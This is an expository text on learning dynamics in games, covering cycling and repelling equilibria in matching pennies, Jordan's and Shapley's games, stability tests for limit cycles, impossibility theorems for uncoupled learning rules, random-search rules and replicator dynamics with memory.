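Averaging a table of probabilities is easy, but Hait and colleagues note that averaging can be cumbersome for neural networks. Averaging two networks' parameters does not generally produce the average of their strategies. One alternative is to store copies of the network during training and pick one at random in every round. In a one-shot game like matching pennies, this plays the average strategy exactly. But if we keep the same copy for a series of rounds, an opponent can learn which copy it is and exploit it.

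Deploying the final network instead of the average can make a player predictable. After 10,000 rounds of exponential weights with γ = 0.1, each player's average probability of showing heads is close to one half, but a player's final strategy may show the same side nearly every time, and an opponent who notices this wins nearly every round.

Averaging doesn't help when algorithms learn while in use. *Agentic Markets* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) describes online markets in which sellers' algorithms set prices and learn from the profits they earn. Customers pay the current price, so a good average over the past year doesn't protect them from price cycles. The sellers usually see only their own profits, which is the setting with the slowest rates in the table above. Those rates hold for zero-sum games, though, and price competition is generally not zero-sum.

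The next table compares the learning rules in matching pennies, with small fixed steps for the rules that use steps. Unless otherwise noted, "own payoffs" means what a player would earn by playing each side of the coin against the opponent's current strategy.

| Rule | Current play | Time average | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | Spirals outward to the edge | Approaches one half | Own payoffs |
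| Fictitious play | Always pure | Approaches one half, error about 1/√n | Opponent's past actions |
| Optimistic fictitious play | Always pure | Approaches one half, error about 1/n | Opponent's past actions |
| Alternating exponential weights | Keeps circling near the center | Approaches one half | Own payoffs, and an agreed order of updates |
| Optimistic exponential weights | Converges | Converges | Own payoffs in the last two rounds |
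| Extragradient | Converges | Converges | Own payoffs at a joint trial move |
| Forgetting | Converges; biased in asymmetric games | Same limit as current play | Own payoffs |
| Win or learn fast | Converges | Converges | Own payoffs, and whether she is winning |
| Anticipating the opponent (LOLA) | Converges | Converges | Opponent's payoffs and step size |
| Playing the running average (Cai and colleagues) | Converges | Converges | Own payoffs, if the opponent uses the same method |
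| Shrinking logarithmic penalty (Fiegel and colleagues) | Converges | Converges | Only the payoff she actually receives |

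## Mixed equilibria that repel, and the cycles and sets that attract instead

In matching pennies, play under the replicator equation circles the mixed equilibrium without moving away from it, and a small change to the learning rule can make it spiral inward. Many other mixed equilibria repel play. In two-population Hawk-Dove, the repelled play ends at a strict equilibrium. In a game with no strict equilibrium, play can't end at one, and in two well-known examples it approaches a cycle on which even the time averages never converge.

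### Why the eigenvalues sum to zero

At an interior equilibrium of a game with any number of separate learners, a player's own deviation doesn't affect the payoff differences between her strategies, as in the volume argument, so the deviation neither grows nor shrinks by itself. Every diagonal entry in the matrix of the linear approximation is therefore zero. The eigenvalues also sum to zero, because their sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries.

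If one eigenvalue has a negative real part, another must therefore have a positive one, and the equilibrium repels play in some direction. Otherwise, all the eigenvalues are imaginary, as in matching pennies. For two players, this also follows from the pairing of each eigenvalue λ with −λ, but the sum rule holds for any number of players.

With three players and two strategies each, the matrix has three rows, so at least one eigenvalue is real. The equilibrium repels unless that eigenvalue is exactly zero, so a neutral equilibrium like the one in matching pennies can arise in such a game only by coincidence.

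### When both players could gain by leaving

With two players and two strategies each, there is a simple economic difference between equilibria that repel and equilibria that don't. Let p and q be the equilibrium probabilities of each player's first strategy, and u and v the deviations from them. Apart from terms that a player cannot influence, the players' gains over the equilibrium are auv and buv, where a and b depend on the game. Near the equilibrium the replicator equations are

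du/dt ≈ p(1 − p)av, dv/dt ≈ q(1 − q)bu,

and the square of each eigenvalue is p(1 − p)q(1 − q)ab. In matching pennies a is 4 and b is −4, so one player's gain is the other's loss and the eigenvalues are imaginary. In Hawk-Dove both are −2. If one player moves towards hawk and the other towards dove, both gain by this measure, and the equilibrium is a saddle.

So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, extend this link to any number of players and strategies. Each learner in their model moves in some direction that raises the learner's own payoff, though not necessarily the steepest one. An equilibrium is uniformly stable if all its eigenvalues are imaginary whichever such directions the players take. So and Ma prove that if this condition holds at an interior equilibrium and at all states near it, the equilibrium is weakly Pareto optimal among nearby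 states, meaning that none of them is better for every player.

The proof is easiest to follow when each player has two strategies. If some players learn so slowly that they hardly move, the eigenvalues for the remaining players must still be imaginary. Nonzero imaginary eigenvalues come in pairs iω and −iω, whose product ω² is positive, so the determinant for every subset of players is positive or zero. A classical theorem about such matrices then implies that at every nearby state at least one player gains nothing.

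The result holds only "up to strategic equivalence", meaning it ignores any part of a player's payoff that her own choice does not affect. For example, suppose each player in matching pennies gets an extra 4 whenever the opponent shows heads. This bonus doesn't change either player's incentives, so learning proceeds exactly as before and the equilibrium is still uniformly stable. Each player earns 2 on average at the equilibrium, but both would earn more if they always showed heads, with 5 going to the row player and 3 to the column player.

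So and Ma contrast their result with strict equilibria, which can attract even when everyone would be better off elsewhere. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection attracts although both players would earn 3 instead of 2 by cooperating. But this loss is like the missed bonus in matching pennies. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, and a learner who looks only at her own payoffs ignores the 2 she gives. If we leave out these gains to the other player, mutual defection is optimal too.

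The stag hunt is a better example of the contrast. Hunting stag instead of hare gains a player 4y − 3, where y is the probability that the other player hunts stag. Both players would therefore gain 1 by switching from hare to stag together, and this gain does depend on their own choices. All-hare still attracts. However, a mixed equilibrium of a two-player game cannot be uniformly stable if the players have such a joint gain. Halving both deviations cuts both gains to a quarter but leaves them positive, so the players could also gain by deviating slightly.

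### How fast smoothed best replies converge

So and Ma also study a learning rule that converges to uniformly stable equilibria. In each round, a player moves a fraction η of the way from her current strategy to a smoothed best reply, the strategy that maximizes her payoff minus β times a convex penalty. With the entropy penalty, β corresponds to the temperature in Q-learning.

In matching pennies the smoothed best reply to a small deviation v is v/β for the row player, and the column player's is −u/β. One round therefore gives

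new u ≈ (1 − η)u + (η/β)v, new v ≈ (1 − η)v − (η/β)u,

which multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √((1 − η)² + η²/β²). This factor is below 1 only if η is less than 2β²/(1 + β²). With β = 0.1, the best choice of η is about 0.01, and the distance halves in 139 rounds. With β = 0.01, the best choice is about 0.0001, and halving takes about 13,900 rounds.

In most games β also determines how far from the equilibrium the players settle. This error is roughly proportional to β, so reducing it by a factor of ten takes about a hundred times as many rounds. This is the rate of order T^(−1/2) that So and Ma prove for play that starts near an equilibrium whose surroundings are uniformly stable. At strict equilibria, however, the error shrinks exponentially in 1/β with the entropy penalty, and the players don't need smaller steps as β falls.

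In two-population Hawk-Dove, the same rule multiplies the difference u − v by 1 − η + η/(2β). When β is below 1/2, this factor exceeds 1 for every η, so smaller steps slow the departure but don't prevent it. So and Ma prove that every interior equilibrium that is not uniformly stable repels in this way under at least some choices of penalty. They believe that almost all penalties have this effect, but have not proved it.

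These results bear on Hofbauer and Sigmund's conjecture that an isolated interior equilibrium of a two-player game is stable under the replicator equation only if the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. With two strategies each, the conjecture follows from the formula for the eigenvalues, since a stable isolated equilibrium needs a and b of opposite signs. With three strategies each, all the eigenvalues can be imaginary even in games that are not equivalent to zero-sum ones, and whether play drifts away then depends on the terms that the linear approximation leaves out. Hofbauer and Sigmund based the conjecture on an analysis of these terms, which found that such equilibria are generically unstable. A theorem by So and Ma reaches a similar conclusion but does not settle the conjecture, because it assumes stability under every rule that raises the players' own payoffs, not just under the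 replicator equation.

### Three players in a circle

In 1993 James Jordan described a game with three players in which learning never settles. In one version of it, each player shows heads or tails, and earns 1 by differing from the player before her in the circle and 0 by matching. Player 1 compares her choice with player 3's. Since three players in a circle cannot all differ from their neighbors, at least one of them always wants to switch. If xᵢ is player i's probability of heads, the replicator equations are

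dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)(1 − 2xᵢ₋₁).

The only equilibrium has all three probabilities at 1/2. Its eigenvalues are −1/2 and 1/4 ± 0.43i, so play moves towards it only if all three players start with equal probabilities. From other starts, play spirals outward towards the edges of the cube of possible states, where it passes through six of the eight pure profiles:

THT → HHT → HTT → HTH → TTH → THH → THT.

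At each of these profiles, exactly one player matches the player before her, and she is the next to switch.

Play stays longer at each profile than at the one before. Suppose player 1 has just switched to heads because the accumulated payoff of heads has caught up with that of tails. Player 3 keeps showing tails for two more stays, during which the lead of heads grows by 1 per unit of time. Then player 3 switches to heads, and the lead shrinks at the same rate. Player 1 switches back only when the lead is gone, so the third stay lasts as long as the previous two together. Successive stays therefore grow like the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, and each eventually lasts about 1.62 times as long as the one before.

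This calculation is exact if every player always uses the strategy with the highest score, as in continuous-time fictitious play. Under the replicator equation, the differences between scores eventually become so large that players use nearly pure strategies except around the times when they switch, so each stay is longer than the last by almost the same factor.

Each stay takes up a fixed fraction of all the time elapsed so far, so averaging never cancels it out. In the long run, each player's average frequency of heads keeps swinging between about 19% and 81%. In matching pennies, each stay lasts only as long as the one before, so it makes up a shrinking fraction of the total time.

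### Shapley's game

Lloyd Shapley found the first game of this kind in 1964, with two players and three strategies each. He defined it by inequalities between payoffs rather than by particular numbers. One version has these payoffs:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **2** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **3** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Two players each choose 1, 2 or 3. The row player wants to match the column player, who wants to be one number ahead, with 1 following 3. In the only equilibrium, both players choose all three numbers with equal probability and earn 1 on average. The replicator equation linearized at this equilibrium has eigenvalues 1/2 ± 0.29i and −1/2 ± 0.29i, so almost all play that starts nearby spirals away. Play then follows the players' best replies through the profiles (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (3,3), (3,1) and back to (1,1), while the three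 profiles where both players get zero become rare.

We can find the length of the stay at (1,2) by following the row player's strategy 2 from the moment she last abandoned it for strategy 3. During the next two stays, at (3,3) and (3,1), strategy 2 falls behind her current strategy by 1 per unit of time. At (1,1) it falls behind by 2 per unit of time, and at (1,2) it catches up by 1. The stay at (1,2) must therefore last as long as the stays at (3,3) and (3,1) plus twice the stay at (1,1). By symmetry, the same rule holds for every stay:

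tₙ = 2tₙ₋₁ + tₙ₋₂ + tₙ₋₃.

If three stays last 1 unit of time each, the next five last 4, 10, 25, 64 and 163. The ratio of each stay to the one before approaches 2.55, so the latest stay eventually makes up about 61% of all the time elapsed by its end. Each strategy's average frequency swings between about 2% and 85%.

The earlier argument that time averages approach an equilibrium works only while the log-ratios stay bounded. Here they grow linearly with time, and the pair of averages instead approaches a closed path with six corners, called the Shapley polygon. *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation* (Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer, 1995) proved for both Shapley's and Jordan's games that the replicator equation's time averages approach the same polygon as fictitious play. Hofbauer and colleagues make this parallel rigorous for many more games in *Time average replicator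 and best reply dynamics*.

The growing stays make the cycle unrealistic. When the stay of 163 units begins, the strategy that will end it has a share of about e⁻¹⁶³, or less than one in 10⁷⁰. In a real population that strategy would be extinct, and play would stop at that profile unless somebody reintroduced the strategy.

### Payoffs along the cycle

Players can earn more by cycling than at equilibrium. In the version of Shapley's game above, each player's average payoff swings between about 1.28 and 1.72 in the long run, compared with 1 at the equilibrium. In *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier*, Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues (2011) found a much larger difference in an uneven version of Jordan's game. A player who shows tails when the player before her shows heads earns M instead of 1, where M is at least 1. In equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/(M + 1), and the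 three together earn 3M/(M + 1), which is always less than 3. At every profile on the cycle, one player earns M, another earns 1 and the third earns nothing, for a total of M + 1. If M is 99, the players earn a total of 100 on the cycle and 2.97 in equilibrium.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that for M of at least 7, play under the replicator equation approaches the cycle from every start at which all strategies are in use, except those where all three probabilities are equal. Their proof starts from the total payoff W. While W is at or below its equilibrium value W*, it rises. Once it is above W*, the product of the three terms xᵢᴹ(1 − xᵢ) starts to fall, because its logarithm changes at the rate

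(M + 1)(W* − W).

The product goes to zero, so play approaches the boundary of the cube. A longer argument then shows that it follows the six-profile cycle there.

The gain in total payoff leaves no player with a long-run average below her equilibrium payoff. The replicator equation keeps each player's total regret bounded, so in the long run her average payoff is at least that of her best fixed strategy. That strategy, either heads or tails, would have earned at least M/(M + 1), her equilibrium payoff, however the player before her behaved on average.

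Ligett and Piliouras (2011) describe the game as a proof of concept. Czechowski and Piliouras (2021) present a more general result in *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning*. For games in which each player's payoff depends on the choices of only one other player, they give conditions under which the time average of the total payoff is at least as high as at a Nash equilibrium.

Such comparisons can be reversed without changing how anybody learns. In Jordan's game with M = 1, the cycle pays 2 in total and the equilibrium pays 1.5. If we fine each player 2 whenever the other two make different choices, the path of play stays the same, because no player can affect her own fine. But on the cycle exactly two of the three pairs of players differ at any time, while at the equilibrium each pair differs half the time, so the cycle now pays −2 and the equilibrium −1.5.

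### Which cycles attract

Many games have cycles of profiles along which players could keep switching to better strategies, but learners do not follow all of them. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, give a test of whether learners follow any proposed cycle, with any number of players. They start from continuous-time fictitious play. While players stay at one profile, the scores change at constant rates, and the time until the next switch depends linearly on the scores. One lap of the cycle therefore multiplies the vector of scores by a fixed matrix.

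The cycle is stable if this matrix has a real eigenvalue that is above 1 and larger in absolute value than all the others, and if scores proportional to its eigenvector make players follow the cycle with a positive stay at each profile. The stays grow by a factor equal to this eigenvalue in each lap. It is about 17.9 in Jordan's game with M = 1 and about 273 in the version of Shapley's game above. In matching pennies the eigenvalue is 1 because a lap returns every score to its old value. Nearby paths then follow their own cycles, and no cycle attracts the others.

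Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a cycle passes this test exactly when it is stable under the replicator equation. The differences between scores grow without bound near such a cycle, as they do near a strict equilibrium, so volume preservation doesn't prevent stability.

Only two players can take part in a cycle of four profiles, such as the one in matching pennies, and each uses two strategies. Players keep following such a cycle exactly when its strategies are those used in some Nash equilibrium, and their time averages then converge to that equilibrium. This convergence depends on the cycle being so short. Vijay Krishna and Tomas Sjöström showed in 1998 that if fictitious play follows a longer cycle in a two-player game with an interior equilibrium, the averages do not converge.

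A computer can test a given cycle in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the length of the cycle. Finding a stable cycle, or proving that none exists, may be much harder, and Biggar and Papadimitriou leave open how hard it is.

### Sink equilibria and closed sets

Some cycles need no calculation. An arrow runs from one pure profile to another if they differ in exactly one player's strategy and switching does not lower that player's payoff. A sink equilibrium is a group of profiles in which following the arrows can lead from any profile to any other, but never out of the group. If the group has only one profile, that profile is a strict equilibrium, because any player who deviates alone gets a lower payoff.

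Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a sink equilibrium that forms a single cycle always attracts under the replicator equation. In Jordan's game this holds for every positive M, including values below 7 that the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues doesn't cover. But Biggar and Papadimitriou prove convergence only from starting points near the cycle, while the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues covers almost every starting point.

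A second generalization of strict equilibrium is a selection of pure strategies for each player that is closed under better replies. This means that when everyone uses only the selected strategies or mixtures of them, any strategy that would earn a player at least as much as her current one is also in the selection. A selection with one strategy per player is closed exactly when it is a strict equilibrium. Ritzberger and Weibull introduced these selections and showed that every game has a minimal one, meaning a closed selection that contains no smaller closed selection. A game may have several minimal selections.

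*The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) proves, for exponential weights and many related rules, that such a selection of strategies attracts nearby play with probability as close to 1 as desired exactly when it is closed under better replies. The result covers optimistic rules and players who see only their own payoffs. The step size can stay constant, although players who see only their own payoffs must still reduce their exploration over time. Strategies outside the set disappear exponentially fast under exponential weights with a constant step, and after finitely many rounds with the quadratic penalty.

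The table shows what the two concepts predict. "Fork" is the two-player version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action that loses 10 to each of the other three.

| Game | Smallest closed sets | Sink equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Mutual defection | Mutual defection |
| Stag hunt | All stag; all hare | All stag; all hare |
| Fork | 9 of 16 profiles | The same 9 profiles |
| Matching pennies | All 4 profiles | All 4 profiles |
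| Jordan's game | All 8 profiles | The 6 on the cycle |
| Shapley's game | All 9 profiles | The 6 on the cycle |

In matching pennies both concepts allow every possible outcome, so one could object that they predict nothing. Boone and Mertikopoulos describe a trade-off between how robust a prediction is and how informative it is. They note that in zero-sum games their result explains why learning finds the strategies that equilibria use but can't be relied on to find more than that.

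This defense is good for matching pennies. Exponential weights takes play to the edge of the square of possible states, and its optimistic version takes play to the center. A prediction that covers both rules therefore has to include both places. If we know the rule, we can predict much more, but the prediction fails for players who learn differently.

The defense is weaker for Shapley's game. Closed sets rule out none of the nine profiles there, although play near the cycle almost never visits three of them and passes through the other six in a fixed order. Sink equilibria identify those six profiles and, because the six form a single cycle, also give their order. They don't give how long play stays at each profile, which depends on the sizes of the payoffs. We need the matrix of Biggar and Papadimitriou for that.

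### Cycles in the laboratory

Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2008), in *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria*, proposed the time average of the Shapley polygon, or TASP, as a prediction that an experiment can test. They assume that players weight recent play more heavily than older play. The stays then stop growing, play goes around the polygon at a steady pace, and its time average converges to a single point. In the version of Shapley's game above, symmetry makes this point the same as the equilibrium, so an experiment that measured only average frequencies could not distinguish the two predictions.

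Timothy Cason, Daniel Friedman and Ed Hopkins therefore added a fourth strategy, called Dumb, to rock-paper-scissors in an experiment published in 2010. They used two versions of the game with different payoffs. In both, the only equilibrium puts a probability of 1/2 on Dumb, but it is stable under learning in one version and unstable in the other. For the unstable game, the TASP puts no weight on Dumb. They also varied how much money was at stake, because higher stakes should make players respond more sharply to payoff differences. For a smoothed best reply, doubling all payoffs has the same effect as halving β, and either change can make a mixed equilibrium start to repel.

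Subjects in the unstable game with high stakes played Dumb less often than those in the other treatments, and their play was farther from equilibrium, as learning theory had predicted. But they still played Dumb at a rate well above the TASP's prediction of zero.

The same three researchers looked for the cycles themselves in a second experiment, published in 2014. Eight subjects each played a version of rock-paper-scissors continuously against the whole group, and a screen showed them how much each choice was currently earning. When the software let them change strategy only gradually, the group's mix of strategies cycled clearly in the direction that learning models predict. When they could change instantly, the cycles were faster and more erratic. In control sessions with separate rounds and simultaneous choices, cycles were weak or absent. Average play was fairly close to the Nash equilibrium,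 though the TASP accounted for some deviations. Because each group played against itself, the experiment tests the one-population theory, in which a mixed equilibrium can attract, and not the theory of separate learners.

Cycles can also appear when people play in separate rounds, but they may be slow enough to miss. Bin Xu, Hai-Jun Zhou and Zhijian Wang had twelve groups of six people play ordinary rock-paper-scissors. In 2013 they reported persistent cycles with an average frequency of 0.029 per round, or about one cycle every 35 rounds.

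## Whether any learning rule can reach equilibrium in every game

No learning rule reaches equilibrium in every game while meeting a short list of natural conditions. Most of the rules that fail in Jordan's and Shapley's games move players toward strategies that earn more, but the result also applies to rules that work differently. Several modified rules work in matching pennies, but a rule that works in every game must drop at least one of the conditions. Rules that drop a condition can do better, though they are usually slower or less accurate.

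### Uncoupled rules

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, consider all rules of the form

dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ),

where x stands for the current strategies of all players and uᵢ for player i's payoff function. Such a rule is uncoupled because Fᵢ does not depend on the other players' payoffs. It is otherwise almost unrestricted. A player may observe exactly what everyone is doing and know her whole payoff function, and she need not move toward better replies.

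They require F to be smooth and consider only games with a single equilibrium. That equilibrium must be a rest point, and play must converge to it from every starting point. Near the equilibrium, play's distance from it must shrink exponentially, so all eigenvalues of the Jacobian of F at that point must have negative real parts.

Reaching equilibrium is easy if we drop uncoupledness. The rule dx/dt = p − x, where p is the equilibrium, converges to p from any starting point, but players need to know everyone's payoffs to work out p.

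The games in which uncoupled rules fail to reach equilibrium are small variations on Jordan's game of three players in a circle. Let player i earn aᵢ for showing heads when the player before her shows tails, 1 for showing tails when that player shows heads, and 0 for matching. All the aᵢ are close to 1. Player i is indifferent when the player before her shows heads with probability aᵢ/(1 + aᵢ), so player 2's payoffs determine player 1's equilibrium strategy. If a₂ rises from 1 to 1.1, player 1's equilibrium probability of heads rises from 50% to 52.4%, although her own payoffs stay the same. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) restates the argument with a₂ as a parameter hidden from player 1.

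Suppose players 2 and 3 both show heads half the time, and player 1 shows heads with some probability near one half. For some value of a₂, this is the equilibrium, so player 1 must stay where she is. But her rule does not depend on a₂, so she must also stay there when a₂ is 1 and the equilibrium is elsewhere. Her own deviation from equilibrium therefore never makes her move, so her diagonal entry in the matrix of the linear approximation is zero. The same is true of the other two players, so the eigenvalues sum to zero and cannot all have negative real parts.

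The replicator equation also has a zero diagonal, and Hart and Mas-Colell show that every rule in their class must have one. The family of games can be as small as we like, provided it contains all games close enough to Jordan's.

Their other example has a strict equilibrium. Two players each choose a point in a disk. Near the center, each wants to be in the same direction as the other but twice as far out, and loses the squared distance from that target. Farther out, the target is also rotated, which leaves the center as the only equilibrium. A player who deviates alone from the center loses, so the equilibrium is strict, but her best reply moves as soon as the other player does. If x and y are the two positions and both players move toward their best replies at rate 1, then

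dx/dt = 2y − x, dy/dt = 2x − y,

and x + y grows at rate 1. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no uncoupled rule in their class converges in all games close to this one. This obstacle disappears with finitely many strategies, where the best reply stays the same near a strict equilibrium.

Each condition of the theorem suggests a way around it.

| Condition | Rules that drop it |
|---|---|
| Players don't use each other's payoffs | Computing an equilibrium first; anticipating the opponent's update |
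| The rule is deterministic | Random search |
| Only current strategies matter | Optimistic updates; payoff filters |
| Play comes to rest exactly at an equilibrium | Q-learning and other smoothed best replies |
| One rule serves all games in the family | Rules for zero-sum, potential or contractive games |

### Equilibria that form a loop

Sharing payoffs does not remove every obstacle. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, allow the players to know everything about the game and still find one that defeats all continuous deterministic rules of a certain kind. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens had introduced the game in 1986:

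| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **2** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **3** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six pure profiles are equilibria: (1,1), (1,3), (2,3), (2,2), (3,2) and (3,1). Each differs from the next, and the last from the first, in one player's strategy. That player is indifferent between the two strategies, so every mixture of them is also an equilibrium. The equilibria form a closed loop of six edges, and there are no others.

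Milionis and colleagues require every equilibrium to be a rest point. They also require a continuous function V that is constant on the loop and falls along every path off it. V measures progress toward equilibrium, as the share of the equilibrium strategy does near a strict equilibrium.

A soap film stretched across the loop illustrates why no rule can meet both requirements. Such a film exists because the space of strategies has no holes. If every point of the film moves according to such a rule, V keeps falling, so the whole film eventually lies in a thin tube around the loop. The film's edge stays fixed because every equilibrium is a rest point, and the film doesn't tear because the rule is continuous. The film must therefore still span the loop, but a film inside the tube can't span the hole in the middle, which is a contradiction. Milionis and colleagues make the argument precise with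 the Conley index, an algebraic description of the holes in an attracting set.

The requirement that V exist is stronger than convergence alone. Milionis and colleagues discuss a rule on a disk,

dx/dt = 0, dy/dt = 1 − x² − y²,

which moves every interior point straight up until it approaches the rim. Every path converges to a rest point, but a path that starts just inside the bottom of the rim crosses the whole disk first. At any finite time some points near the bottom have barely moved, so the disk never lies entirely in a thin ring around its edge. A similar rule exists for the game above. The theorem therefore excludes stable convergence to the set of equilibria, but not convergence as such.

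Accepting approximate equilibria does not always help. An ε-equilibrium is a state in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis et al., 2022), an earlier version of the work, shows that when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the loop persists for ε up to about 0.09. Small changes to the payoffs don't break the loop, so the failure covers a set of games with positive volume. But this version requires every approximate equilibrium to be a rest point, which is a stronger requirement than reaching just one of them.

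Loops also arise in zero-sum games when players choose numbers instead of mixed strategies. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) studies first-order equilibria, which are states where no player can raise her payoff at a positive rate by moving slightly in any allowed direction. They are a common target when payoffs are not concave and true equilibria may not exist. In the paper's example, each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1, and the payoff is a quadratic function of all six. The first-order equilibria form a six-edge loop plus one isolated point.

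The film argument then applies again, even if step sizes change over time. It also covers optimistic and extragradient methods, provided that their memory returns to the same neutral state at every equilibrium. Soleymani and colleagues note that the argument doesn't rule out random rules, discontinuous rules, or rules that aim for a single selected equilibrium. Nor does it apply to matching pennies and other finite zero-sum games, because each player's equilibrium strategies form a convex set, so the equilibria can't form a loop.

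### The difficulty of computing a direction

Almost all finite games are nondegenerate and have an odd number of isolated equilibria, so a loop is impossible. For these games, some learning rules meet the requirements of Milionis and colleagues. The simplest moves straight toward one chosen equilibrium z from everywhere, slowing down near the other equilibria so that they are rest points too. The distance to z serves as V.

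Under this rule, a strict equilibrium can fail to attract nearby play. If we choose all-hare as z in the stag hunt, play that starts with 99% stag hunters moves toward all-hare, although all-stag is strict. *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) gives a second construction that avoids this problem in the stag hunt. It orders the equilibria along a line, and the first, third, fifth and so on each attract play from their own region. The equilibria in between lie on the boundaries of these regions. In the stag hunt, both strict equilibria attract, and the mixed equilibrium lies on the boundary between their regions.

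Both constructions require knowing the equilibria in advance, and no known algorithm finds even one quickly in every game. Finding one is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in the class (P = PPAD). Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible.

Biggar and colleagues ask whether a convergent rule could at least have steps that are quick to compute. The steps of their first construction cannot be computed quickly unless P = PPAD. If they could, we could compute the rule's direction at a single point and search the line in that direction for an equilibrium. This search is fast, at least with two players, because the set of strategies in use can change only at the ends of the line. There are therefore at most three sets to check, and finding an equilibrium for each only requires solving linear equations.

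If steps in the second construction were quick to compute, we could quickly test whether a game has more than one equilibrium. At a random point, the direction of the step leads straight to an equilibrium if there is only one, and almost never does if there are several. A fast test for this is known to imply fast randomized algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, which is considered unlikely. Biggar and colleagues also consider rules of any form for which both the step and V are quick to compute. Finding an equilibrium would then be a local search problem, since we could follow V downward, and PPAD would equal a smaller class, CLS, which is also considered unlikely.

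They conjecture that P = PPAD would follow from quick steps alone, without a quick V. This is hard to prove because a convergent rule may need exponentially many steps, so following it may not find an equilibrium quickly. To show how little one can learn from a few steps, they imagine a prover who may query a supposedly convergent rule at points of her choice. An adversary answers with tiny steps of a standard rule that the prover could have computed herself. Unless P = PPAD, in some games the prover fails to find even an approximate equilibrium this way, and the adversary can still complete the answers into a convergent rule. A proof of the conjecture will probably need more than such queries.

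### Random search

Players who may randomize can search for an equilibrium by trial and error. Each player can check only her own payoffs, so none can recognize an equilibrium alone. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, solve this problem with a rule based on the last two rounds. If every player has just repeated her action, a player whose own action is a best reply plays it again. Otherwise she picks an action at random. Once the players have chosen a pure equilibrium twice in a row, nobody changes action again, and this eventually happens with probability 1 in every game that has a pure equilibrium.

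In the stag hunt, this takes ten rounds on average. Payoffs determine which profiles pass the test but not how often the players try them, so by symmetry play ends at all-stag half the time, compared with about 16% under the two-population replicator equation.

One round of recall isn't enough in general. With so little recall, a player who is best-replying must always repeat her action, because the others' payoffs might make the current profile the only equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell add a third action to Jordan's game so that the only pure equilibrium is for all three players to choose it. If the players start by using only the original two actions, and don't all choose the same one, only one player at a time is ever free to change her action, so they never reach the equilibrium.

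Finding a mixed equilibrium takes a longer search, in which the players try out blocks of rounds. If everyone repeats a block exactly, each player checks whether her frequencies in it are nearly a best reply to the others' frequencies. If every player's frequencies pass, they all play them as mixed strategies forever. This converges to an approximate equilibrium in every game, but the players have to store the frequencies. Recalling a fixed number of recent rounds isn't enough, however large the number. At a mixed equilibrium, chance will eventually produce a long run of identical profiles, after which a player can't tell whether she is in another game where that profile is the only equilibrium.

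Dean Foster and Peyton Young pioneered learning rules that search randomly for an equilibrium. In one of their rules, each player responds to a guess about the opponents' behavior and draws a new guess when observed play contradicts the old one. Play is close to equilibrium most of the time, but it moves away infinitely often.

Random search is slow. With ten players, two actions each and a single pure equilibrium, the two-round rule takes about a million rounds on average, because all ten must happen to play the equilibrium twice in a row. With 20 players it takes about a trillion. More efficient rules exist, but *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that, in the worst case, every uncoupled rule needs a number of rounds exponential in the number of players even to get within some fixed distance of equilibrium.

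The players must also be willing to try bad actions. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that forbidding a player to choose her currently worst action rules out convergence in general. Each player in Jordan's game has only two actions, so this ban would force her to play a best reply in every round.

### Adding memory to the replicator equation

Memory can help without any randomness. Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026), in *Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games*, start from the replicator equation and add to each strategy's accumulated payoff the output of a filter, which is a weighted sum of its past payoffs. The simplest filter lets old payoffs fade at rate 1:

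drᵢ/dt = payoff of i, dmᵢ/dt = payoff of i − mᵢ,

with xᵢ proportional to exp(rᵢ + mᵢ).

In single-population rock-paper-scissors, with payoffs of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, play under the ordinary replicator equation circles the equal mix forever. With this filter, small deviations from the equal mix shrink at rate 1/2, or by a factor of 100 in about 9.2 units of time. Recent payoffs are ahead of accumulated ones in the cycle, so giving them extra weight pushes play toward the equal mix, much as optimistic updates do.

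Abdelraouf and colleagues prove that a strictly passive filter makes every isolated interior equilibrium of a contractive game attract nearby play. A game is contractive if

(x − y)·(Ax − Ay) ≤ 0

for all population states x and y, so that strategies which gain users don't on balance gain payoff. Zero-sum rock-paper-scissors and one-population Hawk-Dove both meet this condition. A filter is strictly passive, roughly, if its output always lags or leads an oscillating payoff by less than a quarter of a cycle.

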